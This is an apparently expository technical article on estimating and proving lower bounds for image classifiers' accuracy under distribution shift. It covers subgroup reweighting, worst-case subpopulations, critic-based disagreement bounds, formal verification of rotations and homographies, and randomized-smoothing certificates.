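For two groups, the change in overall accuracy is the change in one group's share times the gap in accuracy between the groups, here 0.4 × (50 − 95) = −18 points. A proposition in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) covers the loss with any number of groups. The effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ in risk, and whether the shift is toward high-risk groups. Even a large change in proportions doesn't reduce overall performance if the model does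 equally well on every group.

Adding strong darkening to the perturbation set would extend the bound to night photographs only if darkened day photographs were as hard for the model as real night ones. They probably aren't, because darkening doesn't add headlight glare or change the number of pedestrians.

The same arithmetic applies to classes. A model that is right on 98% of sound hazelnuts and 60% of cracked ones is 96.1% accurate when 5% of the nuts are cracked. After a bad harvest with 40% cracked, it is 82.8% accurate.

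### New objects and changed labels

Now suppose 5% of the scenes the model sees in use show electric scooters, which appear in no test image. The model has no class for scooters, so it gets all of these scenes wrong. If the other scenes still match the test set, accuracy is at least 0.95 × 85%, or 80.75%. The search can't measure performance on the scooter scenes because the test set has no scooters to rotate or darken. Pasting scooters into the test photographs would change the correct answers, making them new test images rather than perturbations of the old ones.

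*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes the same limit in medicine. An evaluator can change how often events occur in a dataset, but can't evaluate a model in situations the dataset doesn't contain. In the paper's example, some events occur in intensive care but never in an emergency department, so emergency department records alone don't allow a reliable estimate of a model's performance in intensive care.

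Labels can change while the images stay the same. Suppose 100 of a factory's 1,000 test parts have shallow scratches that count as acceptable, and the model correctly accepts them under every permitted change. A new customer then rejects scratched parts. The model is now wrong about all 100, so its guaranteed accuracy falls from, say, 85% to 75%. If the factory knows the new rule, it can relabel the test images and repeat the search. This is harder when the rule drifts without anyone writing it down, for instance because new inspectors are stricter.

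Some error bounds have a separate term for changed labels. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that a model's errors under two distributions differ by at most a measure of the distance between the distributions plus a joint error $\lambda$. The joint error is the lowest total error that any single model in the class under study can achieve on the two distributions. In the scratch example the images are identical, so every model must be wrong about each scratched part under one standard or the other, and $\lambda$ is at least 10%. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new conditions, as Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD*. An evaluator who has those labels can measure the model's accuracy directly.

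### Separate scores for each group

A change in the mix of known groups is the easiest of these problems to fix. The evaluator sorts the existing results by group, computes a per-sample worst-case score $A_g$ within each, and weights the scores by the proportions expected in use:

$$A_{\text{new}} \ge \sum_g \pi'_g A_g.$$

The argument for the original bound applies within each group, so the weighted sum is a lower bound if the other conditions hold. With half the scenes at night, the weighted sum is 65%, below the actual 72.5%. If the evaluator knows only that at most half the scenes will be at night, 65% is still a lower bound. With no limit on the mix of scenes, the bound is the lowest group score, 40%.

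No further model runs are necessary, but small groups make the estimate uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 night images and 810 of 900 day images survive the search. The 95% confidence interval for night images runs from about 30% to 50%. Using the lower limits for both groups reduces the bound for an even mix of day and night images from 65% to about 59%.

The weighted bound also fails if the mix of scenes within a group changes. Suppose 80% of the test set's night scenes are on lit roads, where ordinary accuracy is 60%, and 20% are on unlit roads, where it is 10%. This averages to the 50% in the table. If all night driving in deployment is on unlit roads, overall accuracy is (95 + 10)/2 = 52.5%, below the bound of 65%.

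This happens with benchmark data too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. The lowest group accuracy fell notably for most training methods, and by about 34.7% for one method, PDE. Splitting groups more finely helps until the groups are too small to measure, but it doesn't help with scooters or changed inspection rules.

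### The worst subgroup of a given size

Often nobody knows in advance which groups matter. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, therefore consider every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. The evaluator chooses attributes $Z$ on which subgroups may differ, such as the time and place of a photograph. If $\mu(Z)$ is the model's mean loss for given attributes, the worst-case subpopulation loss is

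$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\mu(Z)] = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $Q$ runs over the subgroups of sufficient size. The right side is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the values of $\mu(Z)$, which analysts of financial risk call conditional value-at-risk.

In the driving example, let $Z$ be day or night, $\alpha$ be 20%, and the loss be the error rate. The worst subgroup then consists of all the night scenes, which are 10% of the data, and an equal number of day scenes. Its error rate is 27.5%, so its accuracy is 72.5%, as in the counterexample. A subgroup with a larger share of night scenes would require a smaller $\alpha$.

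The choice of attributes matters just as much. If $Z$ singled out individual images, the worst 20% would contain every error in the test set, and its error rate would be 9.5/20 = 47.5%. This limit holds for more shifts, but few real shifts would concentrate all the model's errors like this.

Each image provides only one loss, not the mean loss over images with the same attributes, so Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate $W_\alpha$ in two stages. They split the data, fit a second model on one half to predict the loss from the attributes, and average the highest fraction $\alpha$ of its predictions on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that in a similar estimator, the second model may smooth over rare groups with high loss, which makes the estimated worst-case loss too low.

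An evaluator can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest subgroup size that meets it. If 80% accuracy is acceptable in the driving example, that size is 30%, because night scenes can make up at most one-third of a subgroup that large.

Li, Namkoong and Xia tried the method on satellite images of 62 classes of buildings and land use. They compared four models on images from 2002 to 2013, then checked them on images from 2016 to 2018.

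| Model | Accuracy (loss), 2002–2013 | Accuracy (loss), 2016–2018 | Accuracy (loss), Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% (2.78) | 56% (2.84) | 38% (3.08) |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% (2.78) | 53% (3.50) | 33% (5.41) |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% (2.44) | 51% (2.94) | 31% (4.46) |
| DPN-68 | 61% (2.75) | 53% (3.55) | 31% (5.61) |

On the older images, the DenseNet with invariant training had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss, and its lead grew as $\alpha$ shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT blends the original CLIP model with a version trained further on satellite images. It also performed best on the later images, especially in Africa. The method therefore picked the right model without using any later images, although the comparison included only four models.

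Performance varied little by region or year alone but substantially across combinations of the two, so checking one attribute at a time would have missed the combinations where performance was worst. Worst-case loss rose significantly for every model when subgroups could also differ in their mix of classes. None of these figures is a guaranteed limit for 2016 to 2018, because new buildings and sensors can change the images within a region as well as their proportions.

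### Shifts in chosen variables

The worst subgroup may combine changes that never occur together. Subbaswamy and colleagues let the evaluator choose which variables keep a fixed distribution and which may vary given those. Their method looks for the worst subsample of a given size that keeps the same share of the data at every value of the fixed variables. For a car's camera, an evaluator could fix the distribution of times of day and road types and let the weather vary.

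Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their worst-case subsample method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. Doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients at one hospital and 23% at another with a similar population. Using 10,000 patients from the first hospital, the researchers held demographics and disease fixed and let test orders vary. The worst 39% subsample had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's estimated accuracy on it roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the 39% size, so the result supports the method when someone can predict the size of the shift.

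Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe shifts by explicit parameters instead of a subgroup size. For a yes-or-no attribute $W$, such as night, that depends on other variables $Z$, they add a number $\delta$ to the log-odds:

$$P_\delta(W=1 \mid Z) = \sigma\big(\eta(Z) + \delta\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

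Here $\eta(Z)$ is the original log-odds. Raising the share of night scenes from 10% to 50% requires $\delta = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. With many attributes, $\delta$ has many components, and the evaluator limits its length.

Reweighting the existing images gives an estimate of the loss for any $\delta$, but the estimate is noisy when a few images get large weights. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near $\delta = 0$ by a quadratic, whose slope and curvature they estimate from the original data. A standard algorithm then finds the worst $\delta$ within the limit. In the driving example, the quadratic gives

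$$0.095 + 0.0405\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0324)\,\delta^2,$$

which is an error rate of 26.2% at $\delta = 2.20$. The exact rate is 27.5%. The approximation is close, but the accuracy it gives is too high, so it can't serve as a bound without an allowance for its error.

For their vision experiment, Thams and colleagues used an image generator to produce faces from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a ResNet-50 classified the faces as male or female. Because they controlled the generator, they could produce new faces under any shift and measure the true accuracy. They allowed 31 parameters to vary, limited the total length of the shift to at most 2, and repeated the search on 100 validation sets.

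Accuracy on the original mix was 91.2%. It fell to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found by the quadratic method and 88.9% under those found by a reweighting search. The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of the repetitions. In one typical case, its shift did more harm than any of 400 random shifts of the same length. That shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%, which suggests that the network relied on these associations. When shifts could have a length of up to 8, accuracy dropped by an average of 23 points.

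The reweighting search also underestimated accuracy under the shifts it picked, giving 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. A search that maximises a noisy estimate tends to pick shifts for which the noise makes accuracy look worse than it is. The corresponding estimate from the quadratic method was 86.3%, much closer to the true 87.4%.

Both methods require recorded values of the relevant attributes, and images with given attributes must look the same in use as in the test set. Thams and colleagues state the second requirement as a limitation. A dirty lens violates this requirement because it changes how every face looks without changing anyone's age or hair. Per-sample perturbations cover this kind of change.

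### Moving and reweighting together

In the driving example, perturbation alone gives a score of 85%, and a shift to half night scenes alone gives an accuracy of 72.5%. Both together give 65%, which testing the two shifts separately would not have shown.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine them in a single search. They set a level of loss and ask how small a change to the test data can reach it. Each data point $\hat z$ may move to a new position $z$, and its weight may change from 1 to $w$, with the average weight staying at 1. One of their formulas for the cost of the change is

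$$\theta_1\, w\, d(z, \hat z) + \theta_2\,(w \ln w - w + 1),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance moved. The evaluator sets the price of moving with $\theta_1$ and the price of reweighting with $\theta_2$. An infinite $\theta_1$ leaves only reweighting, and an infinite $\theta_2$ leaves only moving. Changing a label always costs infinitely much, so changes in the meaning of labels remain outside the test.

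A model is stable if even the smallest change that harms its performance is large. The size of that change is useful for comparing models but doesn't directly give an accuracy that a user can rely on.

The per-sample search fits this scheme if moving an image to a permitted version is free and every other move is forbidden. Each image then moves to its worst version, and only reweighting costs anything. With $\theta_2 = 1$, the lowest cost of raising an error rate from $e$ to $r$ is

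$$r \ln\frac{r}{e} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-e}.$$

In the driving example, reaching 35% errors from the ordinary 9.5% costs 0.24. Starting from the 15% under worst-case perturbations, it costs 0.12. A change of mix only half as large by this measure is therefore enough to do the same harm. (The weights here apply to individual images, so the cheapest plan gives more weight to exactly the images that the model gets wrong.)

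Blanchet and colleagues ran their experiments on tables of personal and medical data rather than images. On an income-prediction task, training on altered inputs gave the most stable model when the test favoured moving data points, while training that emphasised high-loss examples did best when the test favoured reweighting them. For neural networks, they move the points by gradient ascent, which often gets stuck when searching over rotations. An incomplete search would overstate how large a shift is needed to harm the model, making the model look more stable than it is.

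*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also supports testing the two together. It separates changes in the population from changes in how a case turns into data, which it calls "materialization" changes. When both occurred, reproducing both in the test data generally gave better estimates of performance than reproducing only one. Reproducing the population change also generally improved estimates of how much a model would gain from repairing a fault in the data. In the driving example, an engineer deciding whether to replace a noisy night camera should estimate the benefit for the mix of scenes the car encounters, not for a test set with few night scenes.

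### Bounds from unlabelled images

Once a system is deployed, unlabelled images from the new conditions are usually easy to collect. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses them to bound the model's error. For a model $f$ and a second classifier $h$, the disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(f,h)$ is the share of deployment images on which the two disagree, minus the share of test images on which they disagree. If $h$ were always right, $f$ would be wrong whenever the two disagreed, and $\Delta$ would equal the increase in $f$'s error rate from testing to deployment.

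Nobody has a classifier that is always right, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic. It learns to agree with $f$ on the test images and disagree with it as much as possible on the images in use. If the true labels produce no larger a discrepancy than the critic $h'$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}_{\text{use}} \le \text{err}_{\text{test}} + \hat\Delta(f, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

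where $\hat\Delta$ is the discrepancy measured on $n_S$ test images and $n_T$ images in use, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Take 10,000 images of each kind and $\delta = 1\%$, which makes the last term 3.4 points. If the test error is 9.5% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of the test images and 25% of the images in use, the error in use is at most 35.9%. Accuracy is then at least 64.1%.

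The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the model's internal features or its final outputs as input. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both versions on 11 vision datasets and compared them with methods that estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Of those methods, the table includes the one that was valid most often for models trained without domain-adversarial training. Domain-adversarial training makes a model's features for old and new images hard to tell apart.

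| Method | Valid bounds, other training | Valid bounds, domain-adversarial training | Average gap from true accuracy, other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic using outputs | 98.9% | 75.0% | 14.9 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 13.3% | 6.7 points |

The confidence method comes closer on average but overestimates accuracy in most cases, so it does not work as a bound. The critic that uses outputs fails more often after domain-adversarial training because a critic must tell old and new images apart to agree on one set and disagree on the other. When this version of the bound failed on such models, it overestimated accuracy by 4.75 points on average.

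The condition on the critic is hard to verify without labelled images from deployment. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the case for trusting it on a new dataset rests mainly on how often it has held on others. Using labels, they could confirm the condition with high probability for more than half of their datasets. They also assume that the same labelling rule applies to both sets of images, so the method can't detect that a factory has tightened its standards.

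Two papers from 2025 try to improve the critic. Mishra and Liu observe that some images seen in use look much like test images, so the critic must both agree and disagree with the model on them. They give disagreement less weight on such images, using a separate classifier that estimates whether an image comes from the test set or from use. In their experiments, the bounds were tighter and remained reliable. However, they assume that where the two sets overlap, the model makes no more errors in use than in the test.

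*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses used to train earlier critics, including Mishra and Liu's, can fail to find the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. A smaller discrepancy raises the bound on accuracy, just as an incomplete search over perturbations does. The paper's new loss found a larger discrepancy than existing losses did in almost 80% of the cases tested.

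If images can be labelled, a small random sample from deployment may be more informative than any critic. With 400 labelled images, an evaluator could measure the 72.5% accuracy in the driving example to within about 4 or 5 points, and the labels would also show new objects and changed standards. But the system, or at least its camera, must already be running in the new conditions.

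## What can be proved rather than estimated?

Formal verification can prove that a model is right on every permitted version of an image, including versions nobody has tried. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on the true per-sample worst-case score. Other theorems bound accuracy over a collection of images without examining each one, but they need extra assumptions about the shift or a change to the model.

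### Bounds from both sides

A search can miss a failure, so the score it gives may be too high. A sound proof method never certifies an image on which the model can fail. It may, however, be unable to certify an image on which the model never fails, so the certified share may be too low. Bai and colleagues draw the same distinction for pixel changes, where attacks give upper bounds on accuracy and certificates give lower bounds. For the same model, test images and perturbation set,

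$$A_{\text{cert}} \le A_{\text{ps}} \le A_{\text{found}}.$$

Suppose a search finds a failure on 300 of 1,000 images, and a verifier then certifies 550 of the other 700. That leaves 150 images undecided, so the true worst-case score is between 55% and 70%. A longer search may turn some of the 150 into failures, and a more precise verifier may certify others. Searching first makes sense because it is usually much faster than verification, and images with known failures don't need to be sent to the verifier.

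Certified images also give a confidence limit on true worst-case accuracy. A confidence interval for a searched score covers only how often that particular search finds no failure. If 550 of 1,000 images are certified, the one-sided 95% lower limit on true worst-case accuracy is about 52% for images from the same source.

### Why a proof can fail on a safe image

A verifier can't run the model at every angle between 0 and 30 degrees, because there are infinitely many. Instead, it checks a larger set of images that contains all the permitted ones and is easier to describe. If the model is right on the whole set, it is right on every permitted image. If the model is wrong somewhere in the set, the verifier has proved nothing, because the error may be on an image that no permitted change produces.

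A picture of two pixels is enough to show this. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 as the picture turns through the permitted range, let both pixels have the value $t$, and let the model be right whenever

$$x_1 - x_2 + 0.4 > 0.$$

The two pixels are always equal, so the left side is always 0.4 and the model is always right. A simple verifier records only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1. It must then allow for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, which gives −0.6, so it can't certify the picture.

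Splitting the range into quarters helps because the recorded values can differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter, which keeps the left side at 0.15 or more. The verifier can then certify the whole range by proving each quarter separately. A better verifier records each pixel as a function of $t$, so the two cancel and no splitting is needed.

### Proofs for rotation, shear and scaling

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool of the better kind. It builds on an earlier method, DeepG, and covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. For rotation, the basic method has five steps.

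1. Write the value of each pixel as a function of the angle $\theta$. To get the value at some position in the turned picture, turn the position back to where it came from in the original. It usually falls between pixels there, so take a weighted average of the nearest ones.
2. Compute this value at a number of sample angles, and fit a straight line that lies below all the samples but as close to them as possible.
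3. The true value may dip below the line between two samples. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between value and line can change, and lower the line enough to allow for the deepest possible dip.
4. Fit a line above the values in the same way, and repeat for every pixel. Every turned version $g_x(\theta)$ of the image $x$ now satisfies

$$\underline{A}\,\theta + \underline{B} \;\le\; g_x(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{A}\,\theta + \overline{B}.$$

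5. Pass these bounds through the network to get a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. Certify the image if the lowest score of the right class is above the highest score of every other class.

The limit in step 3 is a Lipschitz constant, $L$. If $r(\theta)$ is the height of the pixel's value above the line, then over a range from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$,

$$\min_{\theta} r(\theta) \;\ge\; r\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - L\,\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1}{2}.$$

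A proof can cover the angles between grid points by lowering the line enough to allow for the largest possible drop between them. For example, if a range is 2 degrees wide, with $r = 0.03$ in the middle and $L = 0.05$ per degree, the value can't be more than $0.05 - 0.03 = 0.02$ below the line, so lowering the line by 0.02 is safe. If the tool splits the range in half and finds $r = 0.04$ and $r = 0.02$ in the middle of the two halves, lowering it by 0.005 is enough.

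DeepG makes these corrections by repeated splitting, which is slow. Super-DeepG replaces this with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. Cohen and colleagues report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision. They also report significant certification results on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, without special training against geometric changes.

Speed also improves precision, because a faster tool can split the range of angles into more pieces in the same time. Among the older tools in the comparison, FGV was fast but gave loose bounds because it approximates each operation (a sine, a cosine, a maximum) separately. PWL was more precise than DeepG, but its solver has difficulty with large networks.

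Colour changes should be easier to describe than rotations, because the pixels stay where they are. When brightness changes by some factor, each pixel's value is a linear function of that factor until it reaches the maximum. Under a hue shift, each colour channel rises and falls in straight segments. The main difficulty is then bounding the network's output.

A verifier could also supply the extreme pixel scores needed for a guaranteed lower bound on pooled AUROC in defect detection, but verifying a model as large as CLIP would be hard.

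### Proofs for camera movement

When a camera turns sideways or moves, the perspective changes, and no rotation or stretching of a flat picture reproduces this. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend PWL's method to such changes for flat surfaces, such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. A homography, which relates two views of a flat surface, moves a point $(u_0, v_0)$ horizontally to

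$$u = \frac{H_{11}u_0 + H_{12}v_0 + H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0 + H_{32}v_0 + H_{33}},$$

with a similar formula for the vertical position. The division creates the perspective.

The nine numbers $H_{ij}$ follow from the camera's position and how far it turns and moves, so the evaluator can state the perturbation set in degrees and metres. For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns sideways by 5 degrees, the point at the centre of the new picture comes from 87 pixels away in the old one. A point 500 pixels to one side comes from 114 pixels away, whereas a plain shift would move both points by the same amount.

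If the denominator reaches zero, a pixel's position jumps and its rate of change is no longer bounded, so Durand and colleagues had to extend the calculation. Their implementation was up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. They found systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, and weaknesses to camera motion in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

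The proofs assume that the evaluator knows the lens distortion and that nothing hides the surface as the camera moves. A sign that disappears behind a lamp post is outside the perturbation set. If the camera rotates without changing position, the formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat.

### Proofs against a learned model of the shift

Fog and snow have no simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, describe such changes with a second neural network, a generator $G$ trained on examples of the shift. The generator takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and it produces an altered version of the image. The perturbation set is

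$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta\,\},$$

where the networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ choose a centre and a scale for each image, and $\delta$ limits the size of the change.

Wu and colleagues then join the classifier to the generator, forming one network whose only variable input is $z$. If they can prove that this network gives the right class for every $z$ within the limit, the classifier is right on every picture the generator can make from $x$ within that limit.

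Generators usually end in sigmoids, S-shaped functions that keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, but most verifiers can only handle functions made of straight pieces. The method works around this in four steps.

1. Replace each sigmoid with a region between straight lines that contains the whole curve.
2. Try to prove the result for this simpler network. A proof here also holds for the real network.
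3. If the attempt fails, the solver returns a supposed failure. Check whether every sigmoid in it has its true value. If so, the failure is real.
4. Otherwise, add a bound of two line segments that excludes a false value, and return to step 2.

For example, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so if the supposed failure relies on it being 0.6, the new bound passes through 0.5 and rules that failure out. Wu and colleagues prove that the method reports a proof only if the classifier is right on the whole set.

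The tests used small networks and the first 100 test images that the classifier got right, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. The table shows how many images were certified for some of the shifts.

| Images | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
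| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Doubling the permitted shear reduced the number of certified images from 76 to 4 out of 100. Wu and colleagues suggest that figures like these can help developers identify the changes to which a network is especially vulnerable. But the verifier may have run out of time on some of the 96 uncertified images, so the network doesn't necessarily fail on all of them. An evaluator would need to count the actual failures.

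The same caution applies to a comparison of training methods on MNIST. On sheared images from the generator, a classifier trained to rely on features that stay the same across different groups of data scored 78.7%, and one trained on worst-case pixel changes scored 79.5%. At $\delta = 0.05$, the verifier certified about 91% of the images for both. At $\delta = 0.1$, it certified 37.0% for the first and 73.8% for the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that the first is much less robust, but its structure may instead make proofs harder to find.

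The limit $\delta$ also has no physical unit. A shear of 0.1 is a distance in the generator's input and is scaled differently for each image, so an engineer can't compare it directly with a factory measurement.

The largest uncertainty concerns the generator. If it never learned to produce thick fog, a certified image can still fail in thick fog. If it sometimes produces pictures in which the object is unrecognisable, the verifier may fail to certify a good model. Wu and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter's theorem that, under favourable conditions, a well-trained generator comes close to each real altered image with high probability. Because the match is only close, the proof would have to include all pictures within the remaining distance of the generator's output to cover the real image as well, which would make the proof harder.

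Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice and recommend that people inspect both the generated images and the failures the solver finds. They also note that their method handles only classifiers smaller than common networks such as ResNet.

### Shifts of limited average size

The proofs so far assume a limit on how much each image changes. If an engineer knows only the average change, the per-sample score is not a lower bound.

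An attack can lower accuracy much further if it is allowed to change some images more than others. Bai and colleagues attacked leading networks from RobustBench by changing pixels. Average accuracy was 57.66% when no pixel value in any image could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, and 45.46% when that limit applied only to the root mean square of the changes across images.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound on accuracy for shifts of limited average size. The bound is for a modified model that randomly changes each image, for example by shifting its colours, before classifying it. The theorem applies to any classifier, however large, because the proof depends only on the random change.

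Let $D$ be the original distribution and $\tilde D$ the shifted one, and let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that the randomised model is right on image $x$ with label $y$. The distance $d$ between two images is the size of the smallest permitted change that turns one into the other. It is infinite if no such change exists or if the labels differ. The theorem needs an increasing, concave function $\psi$ that limits how much the random step's output can differ between two images at a given distance:

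$$\text{TV}\big(S(x_1), S(x_2)\big) \le \psi\big(d(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

Here $S(x)$ is the distribution of randomly changed versions of $x$. The total variation, TV, is the share of probability on which two distributions don't overlap. If one can turn $D$ into $\tilde D$ by moving images an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\bar h] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D}[\bar h]\,\Big| \le \psi(\varepsilon).$$

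The proof is short.

1. Pair the images of the two distributions so that the average distance within a pair is at most $\varepsilon$. The average is finite, so the two images in a pair have the same label.
2. Consider one pair. After the random step, the classifier receives images from two overlapping distributions. Its chance of being right can differ only on the part that doesn't overlap, so it differs by at most $\psi(d)$.
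3. Average over all the pairs. The difference in accuracy is at most the average of $\psi(d)$.
4. Since $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance, by Jensen's inequality. Since $\psi$ is also increasing, this is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

For normally distributed random changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the function is

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \text{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\Big).$$

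With $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is erf(0.0884), or 0.099. The shift therefore lowers the randomised model's accuracy by at most 9.9 percentage points. The next table gives the largest possible drop for some other values.

| Average shift ε | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.2 | 19.7 points | 9.9 points |
| 0.5 | 46.8 points | 24.5 points |
| 1.0 | 78.9 points | 46.8 points |

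Kumar and colleagues measure the size of colour shifts in powers of two, so a shift of 1 in the red channel doubles its intensity relative to the other channels, and a shift of 0.2 raises it by 15%. The guarantee for an average shift of 0.2 holds whether every photograph has 15% more red or a fifth of the photographs have twice as much red and the rest are unchanged.

Suppose the randomised model is right on 80,000 of 100,000 independent samples from the original distribution. With 99.9% confidence, its accuracy there is at least 79.6%, so its accuracy after an average shift of 0.2 is at least 69.7%.

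Strong random changes look better in the table, but they also make the images harder to classify. With $\sigma = 0.8$, a typical random step multiplies or divides the intensity of a channel by about 1.7. An evaluator has to compare the guaranteed accuracy at several values of $\sigma$, because the value with the smallest loss may also have the lowest starting accuracy.

For hue, the loss is zero if the random step picks every hue on the colour circle with equal probability, because an image with shifted hue then produces the same distribution as the original. Kumar and colleagues found a similar solution for colour shifts, in which the model receives one randomly chosen colour channel. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. In their other tests, the guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy under merely random shifts, so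 these bounds can be high enough to be useful.

The theorem also bounds a per-sample worst-case score. If an opponent may change each image by at most $\varepsilon$, the average change is also at most $\varepsilon$, so the randomised model's accuracy is at least its original accuracy minus $\psi(\varepsilon)$. This assumes that the opponent chooses each change without knowing the outcome of the random step.

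Several conditions limit where the result applies.

The guarantee applies only to the randomised model, so a factory that tests this model but installs the original classifier without the random step has no guarantee.

Applying a change of size $\theta_1$ and then one of size $\theta_2$ must also give the same image as a single change of size $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. The proof can then treat a change to the image as a change in the size of the random step. Kumar and colleagues prove that their colour, hue, and brightness and saturation changes have this property. Rotations of digital pictures have it only approximately, because each turn blurs the picture slightly and may cut off its corners. Rotations combined with shifts generally don't have it, because the result depends on which comes first.

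Labels must stay the same, and every new image must be reachable from an old one. If 1% of the images in use show a kind of object that is missing from the original distribution, the average distance is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The evaluator can still apply it to the other 99% and subtract one more percentage point for the new objects. Someone must also know or limit the average shift. A log of camera readings could provide an estimate, but it would have the same weakness as before if conditions later change.

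### A bound that holds only for small changes

Bai and colleagues also offer a fast formula for ordinary models, which needs neither a search nor a verifier. It uses the gradient of the loss, here with respect to the pixels of the image. Let $A$ be the accuracy on unaltered images and $A_\delta$ the worst-case accuracy when changes have size at most $\delta$. Then, under their assumptions,

$$\frac{A_\delta}{A} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\delta\,\Upsilon}{W_0 - V_0} + o(\delta),$$

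where $V_0$ is the average loss on all images, $W_0$ is the average loss on the images the model gets wrong, and $\Upsilon$ is the average size of the gradient. (This is the version for a limit on each image. For limits on an average, $\Upsilon$ averages the gradients differently.)

Errors come with a high loss, so if the worst permitted changes raise the average loss only slightly, they can't have caused many new errors.

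For example, let $A$ be 90%, $V_0$ be 0.5, $W_0$ be 2.5 and $\Upsilon$ be 10. For changes of up to 2/255, the formula without its last term gives a ratio of 0.961, or an accuracy of 86.5%. For changes of up to 8/255, it gives an accuracy of 75.9%.

The bound is asymptotic because of its last term, $o(\delta)$, an error that becomes negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero. The theorem does not limit this error at any particular size, such as 2/255 or 8/255. In practice, evaluators leave the term out and hope that the changes are small enough for it to be negligible.

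At a perturbation size of 8/255, the supposed lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack, so it was wrong for those networks. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee on the range where the formula works, though their tests suggest that it is reliable for small perturbations.

The formula is best used as a quick estimate to pick out models worth testing properly, and it doesn't replace a certificate. For a batch of 100 images on the largest type of network tested, computing the lower bound and a matching upper bound took 1.46 seconds, while the attack suite AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds.

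### Worst-case scores as evidence in official testing

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises evaluators to report performance under both average and worst-case perturbations, with the worst one computed separately for each input. The report is official guidance from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for people who test AI models for the US Department of Defense. It encourages worst-case searches even when an attack is unlikely, because they may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss.

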